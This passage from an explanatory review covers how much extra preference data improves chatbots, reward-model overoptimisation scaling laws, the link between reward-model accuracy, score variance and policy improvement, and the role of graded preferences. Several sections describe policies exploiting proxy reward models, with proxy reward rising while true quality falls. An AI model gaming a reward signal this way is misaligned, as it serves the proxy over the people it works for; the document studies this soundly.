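The full method did best with both judges. It won 57.7% of direct comparisons against the version without noise levels (95% confidence interval: 54.3% to 61.0%). This interval accounts for the choice of prompts but not for differences between training runs, and the team trained each main version once. The method also takes considerably more computation than DPO because it requires training five extra chatbots.

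The grades contributed less on their own. The version with only a margin won 54.8% of comparisons with DPO at 8 billion parameters and 50.6% at 1 billion, and it scored slightly below DPO on AlpacaEval. SimPO, which doesn't use grades, beat it on the 800 HelpSteer3 prompts at both sizes. Khorasani and colleagues don't report a version that keeps the noise levels and the length adjustment but drops the margins, so it is unknown how much of the 65.3% depends on preference strength.

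## How far more preference data improves the chatbot itself (2022–2026)

Developers collect comparisons to train a reward model, which they then use to train a better chatbot. Few teams have used human judges to measure how much additional comparisons improve the chatbot, because people would have to rate the answers of dozens of chatbots. Most have used another reward model as the judge. In these simulations, more comparisons keep improving the answers, but very slowly, and a more accurate reward model doesn't always produce a better chatbot.

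### A reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced human annotators with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs and used them to improve a chatbot's answers. Scoring those answers with the gold model showed whether they had really improved.

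The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N selection, in which the chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-N selection is also the first step of rejection sampling. The table shows some of the answers that a proxy reward model with 12 million parameters selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

| Answers to choose from | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
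|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy score never falls as N grows, but the gold score goes up and down. Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly, peaks and then falls, a pattern called overoptimisation. The gold model is also imperfect, since it scored the pothole above the sponge.

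Gao and colleagues found formulas for the average curve. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, K, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers. For best-of-N, K is about ln N − (N − 1)/N, so choosing from 10 answers gives 1.4 and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9. With d as the square root of K:

best-of-N: gold reward = d(α − βd)

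reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how quickly quality rises at the start, and β sets how soon the proxy's errors outweigh further gains. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-N peaks at d = 2, or about 150 answers, with a gain of 1.0. Choosing from 22,000 answers would lower the gain to 0.75. The team settled on the best-of-N formula using results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

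Gao and colleagues suggest two main causes. The first is random error in the proxy scores, which means that part of any high score is luck. If these errors vary as much as true quality does, only half of a gain in proxy score is real. Such errors would slow the improvement in true quality but never reverse it. The second cause, which probably explains the fall in true quality, is that the proxy is scoring answers unlike any in its training data. The patterns it relies on, such as longer answers being better, no longer hold for these answers.

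Methods that train no separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. A quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall in quality is better established than the exact formula.

### A minimum of about 2,000 comparisons

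More comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster.

The team checked whether the small datasets had given the proxies too few training steps. Guessing gives a loss of 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered it to 0.686, four passes lowered it to 0.684, and one pass through 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The extra passes didn't change the gold score, so the proxies needed new comparisons rather than more training steps.

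The minimum amount of preference data probably depends on the language model the reward model starts from. Gao and colleagues used versions of GPT-3 with at most 3 billion parameters. In the later *ResponseRank* experiments, 8-billion-parameter models reached about 75% accuracy on MultiPref after training on roughly 1,600 pairs, though each label combined four people's judgements.

Gao and colleagues found no clear scaling law for dataset size. The coefficients α and β changed smoothly enough with proxy size to predict the peak gold score, but less regularly with dataset size. The team also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to overoptimisation, whether that loss came from a larger model or more data.

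The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests a benefit from collecting comparisons in rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2. If a developer retrains the reward model k times, the predicted gain rises by βd ln k, or about 1.6βd for five rounds. Gao and colleagues derived this by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round, but they didn't test it.

### The best of many draws

Four years later, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT, proposed the missing law, in which the achievable gain over the starting chatbot grows roughly as the square root of ln M or K, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons.

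The idea comes from picking the best of many random draws. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best answer in a larger batch is better on average, but each added answer improves it by less.

| Answers drawn | Expected quality of the best, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 |

These values grow roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. A developer who knew the quality of every answer could take the best one, but in practice developers have limited data and can move the policy only so far, and each limit caps the gain.

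The number of comparisons limits how much preference data can improve the chatbot. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers. If a share p of them would suit a new prompt, the developer has information about roughly 2pM candidates and none about any other answer. The developer can do no better than pick the best of those candidates, so the expected gain is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)), where σ is the standard deviation of quality.

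The ceiling from K starts from the fact that the original policy picks answers without knowing their quality, so its average gain is zero. To do better, the new policy must favour good answers, which moves its probabilities away from the original ones. A standard inequality from information theory says that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive number t. Setting t to √(2K)/σ makes this as small as possible, at σ√(2K). Both ceilings apply at once:

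gain ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

The team also proves that a developer can get within a constant factor of this ceiling by comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers to rank them all. K should therefore grow in step with ln M. A smaller K misses possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

In practice, K may often be the tighter limit. Llama 3's rejection sampling picked the best of 10 to 30 answers, so K was at most 2.4 per round, while even 7,000 comparisons give an ln M of 8.9. Unless very few of those comparisons are relevant to a given prompt, collecting more would not raise the limit for such a round, though it could still bring an imperfect reward model closer to it.

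### From 600 to 300,000 comparisons

To test the law, the team used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. They had a 4-billion-parameter chatbot write 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, then grouped the answers to each prompt into 300 pairs. They trained proxies with 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters on increasingly large parts of this data, from 600 comparisons to all 300,000. For each proxy, they found the number of answers to choose from, N, that gave the highest average gold score on 128 new prompts, testing values up to 8,192.

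The team fitted four formulas, each with two adjustable numbers, to the results. The table shows how much of the variation each formula explained for the smallest proxy, trained on noise-free labels.

| Gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The gain clearly doesn't grow in proportion to M or √M, but the top two formulas are nearly indistinguishable. If both pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise in between. The difference in fit was not statistically significant for this proxy. When noise changed a third of the labels, ln M fitted slightly better, at 0.954 against 0.951. The square-root formula fitted significantly better only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

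The choice between these two formulas hardly matters to a developer, because going from 300,000 comparisons to Llama 2's 1.4 million would add a gain equal to 21% of the earlier rise under one and 25% under the other.

The larger datasets in the experiment also had more prompts and allowed more training. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. The proxies trained in batches of 600 comparisons, so the smallest dataset allowed one update and the largest 500. Part of the early rise may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts or the longer training.

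The experiment also matches the theory less closely than the fit suggests. The proof gets close to the ceiling by comparing each answer with many others, but each answer in the experiment appeared in only one pair, and the test used entirely new answers. In the theory, comparisons provide no information about answers they don't include. The proxies succeeded because they learned from the text which features make an answer good, which the theory doesn't model.

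A model produced all the labels, and the team never trained a chatbot against the proxies. Instead, the team chose among existing answers or reweighted them to imitate the ideal result of reinforcement learning. It lists human preferences and real policy training as future work.

### What 200 times more data buys

HelpSteer2's preference data has about 7,000 comparisons and Llama 2's has 1.4 million. The natural logarithms of these numbers are 8.85 and 14.15, and the square roots of those logarithms are 2.98 and 3.76. Multiplying the data by 200 therefore raises √(ln M) by about 26%. Doubling Llama 2's data to 2.8 million comparisons would raise it by only another 2.4%.

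The 26% is only a rough guide to the gain. If only 1% of the answers in the data were relevant to a typical prompt, the ceiling from data would rise by 44%, because the smaller dataset would have so few relevant answers to begin with. If K were the tighter limit, the ceiling wouldn't rise at all. The calculation also assumes that the extra comparisons resemble the old ones, which wasn't true of Llama 2's weekly batches.

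In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on solutions to 11,000 maths questions. For the same amount of data, using more questions improved best-of-N selection more than using more solutions per question. This supports Meta's choice of varied prompts over longer rankings, although the labels recorded whether a solution was correct, not what people preferred.

Hou and colleagues also trained chatbots with reinforcement learning, and the gains were much smaller than best-of-N selection had suggested. With four answers per prompt, a 9-billion-parameter chatbot's average score on five tests rose from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Most of the improvement came early in training. Over more than 200,000 prompts, the chatbot's reward kept rising while its test results levelled off.

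Larger chatbots gained less. With the 32-billion-parameter reward model, scores on reasoning tests rose by an average of 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter chatbot and 1.9% for one with 200 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern when they compared trained models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. A dataset that clearly improves a small chatbot may therefore improve a large one much less.

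### Does better accuracy carry over?

Touvron and colleagues expected a more accurate reward model to translate directly into a better Llama 2-Chat, everything else being equal. If they were right, the rise in accuracy as Meta added comparisons would be good evidence that more were worth buying.

The claim holds up best when everything else is nearly equal. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, reversing a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold judge for the other nine. The team compared each reward model's accuracy with how much of the possible improvement the chatbot achieved. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Even so, chatbots trained against reward models of similar accuracy could differ considerably.

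Accuracy predicts a chatbot's improvement much less well when the reward models differ in more ways. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, 2026) trained four chatbots of 1 billion to 3 billion parameters against 13 reward models with widely varying benchmark scores. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the chatbot's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Retraining one reward model on more data is closer to the first experiment than to this one, which more closely resembles picking a reward model from a leaderboard.

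Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate reward models train the best chatbots. They used PPO to tune small T5 language models against reward models saved at many stages of training. The best result on each of relevance, factuality and completeness came from a moderately accurate reward model.

This is weak evidence of a general rule. The team used a single question-answering dataset with 3,853 training examples and picked the best result from many combinations of reward model and training length. Many of the reward models were moderately accurate and few were highly accurate, so the best result was more likely to come from a moderately accurate one by chance. The judges were also reward models, with accuracies of only 70% to 78%. Still, the results show that the most accurate reward model doesn't always train the best chatbot.

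### Why the spread of scores matters

A better explanation is the earlier finding that low reward variance slows reinforcement learning. Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter chatbot, using another reward model's scores as the true scores. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the chatbot's answers and other models' answers, and made a sixth by squeezing the true scores closer together without changing their order. The table shows four of the six, with the true scores for comparison.

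| Reward model | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the chatbot's own answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the chatbot's own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained half on each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True scores, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True scores | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

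The chatbot improved much more slowly with the squeezed scores than with less accurate reward models, because learning is faster when scores are more spread out. In the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model even improved the chatbot more than the true scores did. That advantage disappeared with longer training. Because the learned model was less accurate, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

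Across the six reward models, the correlation with the chatbot's early improvement was 0.83 for variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the chatbot's own answers. The artificial model accounts for much of that difference. Ranking the five trained models by variance gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy on the chatbot's own answers, while accuracy on other models' answers gives nearly the reverse order. The safer lesson for developers is to measure accuracy on the current chatbot's answers, which also supports Meta's practice of collecting new comparisons before each round.

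Best-of-N selection is an exception, because the spread of rewards doesn't affect it. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for this method. Improving a reward model's accuracy is therefore more likely to help rejection sampling than PPO.

Some errors in a reward model can even help training. Suppose a chatbot writes an excellent answer 0.1% of the time, a mediocre one 10% of the time and bad ones otherwise, and the true scores are 1, 0.8 and −1. In the simplified model of Shang and colleagues, training pushes each answer up in proportion to its probability times the amount by which its score exceeds the average. The mediocre answer therefore gets a push 89 times as strong as the excellent one. The chatbot soon writes little else, and Shang and colleagues prove that this can last for an arbitrarily long time. A reward model that wrongly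 scored the mediocre answer as bad would lead the chatbot to the excellent one sooner.

Other errors make no difference. If a reward model puts two bad answers in the wrong order but scores both below the chatbot's average, training moves the chatbot away from both. Ignoring these errors usually made accuracy a better predictor of the chatbot's improvement, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### What this means for preference strength

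Preference strength can affect the chatbot by changing the spread of reward scores. The variance of the scores for a prompt is half the average squared gap between two answers drawn at random. Suppose the chatbot gives sound and dangerous rice advice equally often, and also writes "sealed" and "seeled" equally often. If a reward model trained without grades learns a gap of 1.0 for both pairs, they contribute equally to the variance. If a margin then widens the rice gap to 3.0, the rice pair contributes nine times as much as the spelling pair. Rescaling all the scores together would keep that ratio, so training would still concentrate on discouraging the dangerous advice.

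Some training methods remove this effect. Hou and colleagues rescaled the scores to the same average and spread for each prompt, as the popular method GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) also does. Scores of 3 and 0 for the rice answers then become 1 and −1, as do scores of 1 and 0 for the spelling answers. Grades can still affect the spacing among three or more different answers to one prompt, but they no longer make one prompt count for more than another. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so grades help there only if they improve that order.

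The MIT team's theory suggests another use for grades. Its ceiling depends on how many answers the data covers, so even exact quality scores for every answer wouldn't change it. But grades could help a developer get closer to it. In most datasets, each answer appears in only one pair. A developer who knows only which answer won each pair, and can't generalise from the text, has no basis for choosing among the winners, so the expected gain is 0.56σ however large the dataset is. If annotators also reported the exact difference in quality within each pair, the developer could choose the winner with the largest lead. With 1,000 relevant pairs, the expected gain would be about 2.4σ.

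Real grades are coarse and noisy, and real reward models generalise from the text, so the actual benefit must be far smaller. It should be largest where there are few similar comparisons to learn from.

Faithful grades could also slow the later stages of training. If annotators mark an excellent answer "slightly better" than a common, mediocre one, soft labels and learned thresholds keep the gap between their scores small. In the example from Shang and colleagues, a gap this small leaves the chatbot stuck on the mediocre answer. A developer who wants the excellent answer might have to widen the gap beyond what the annotators reported.
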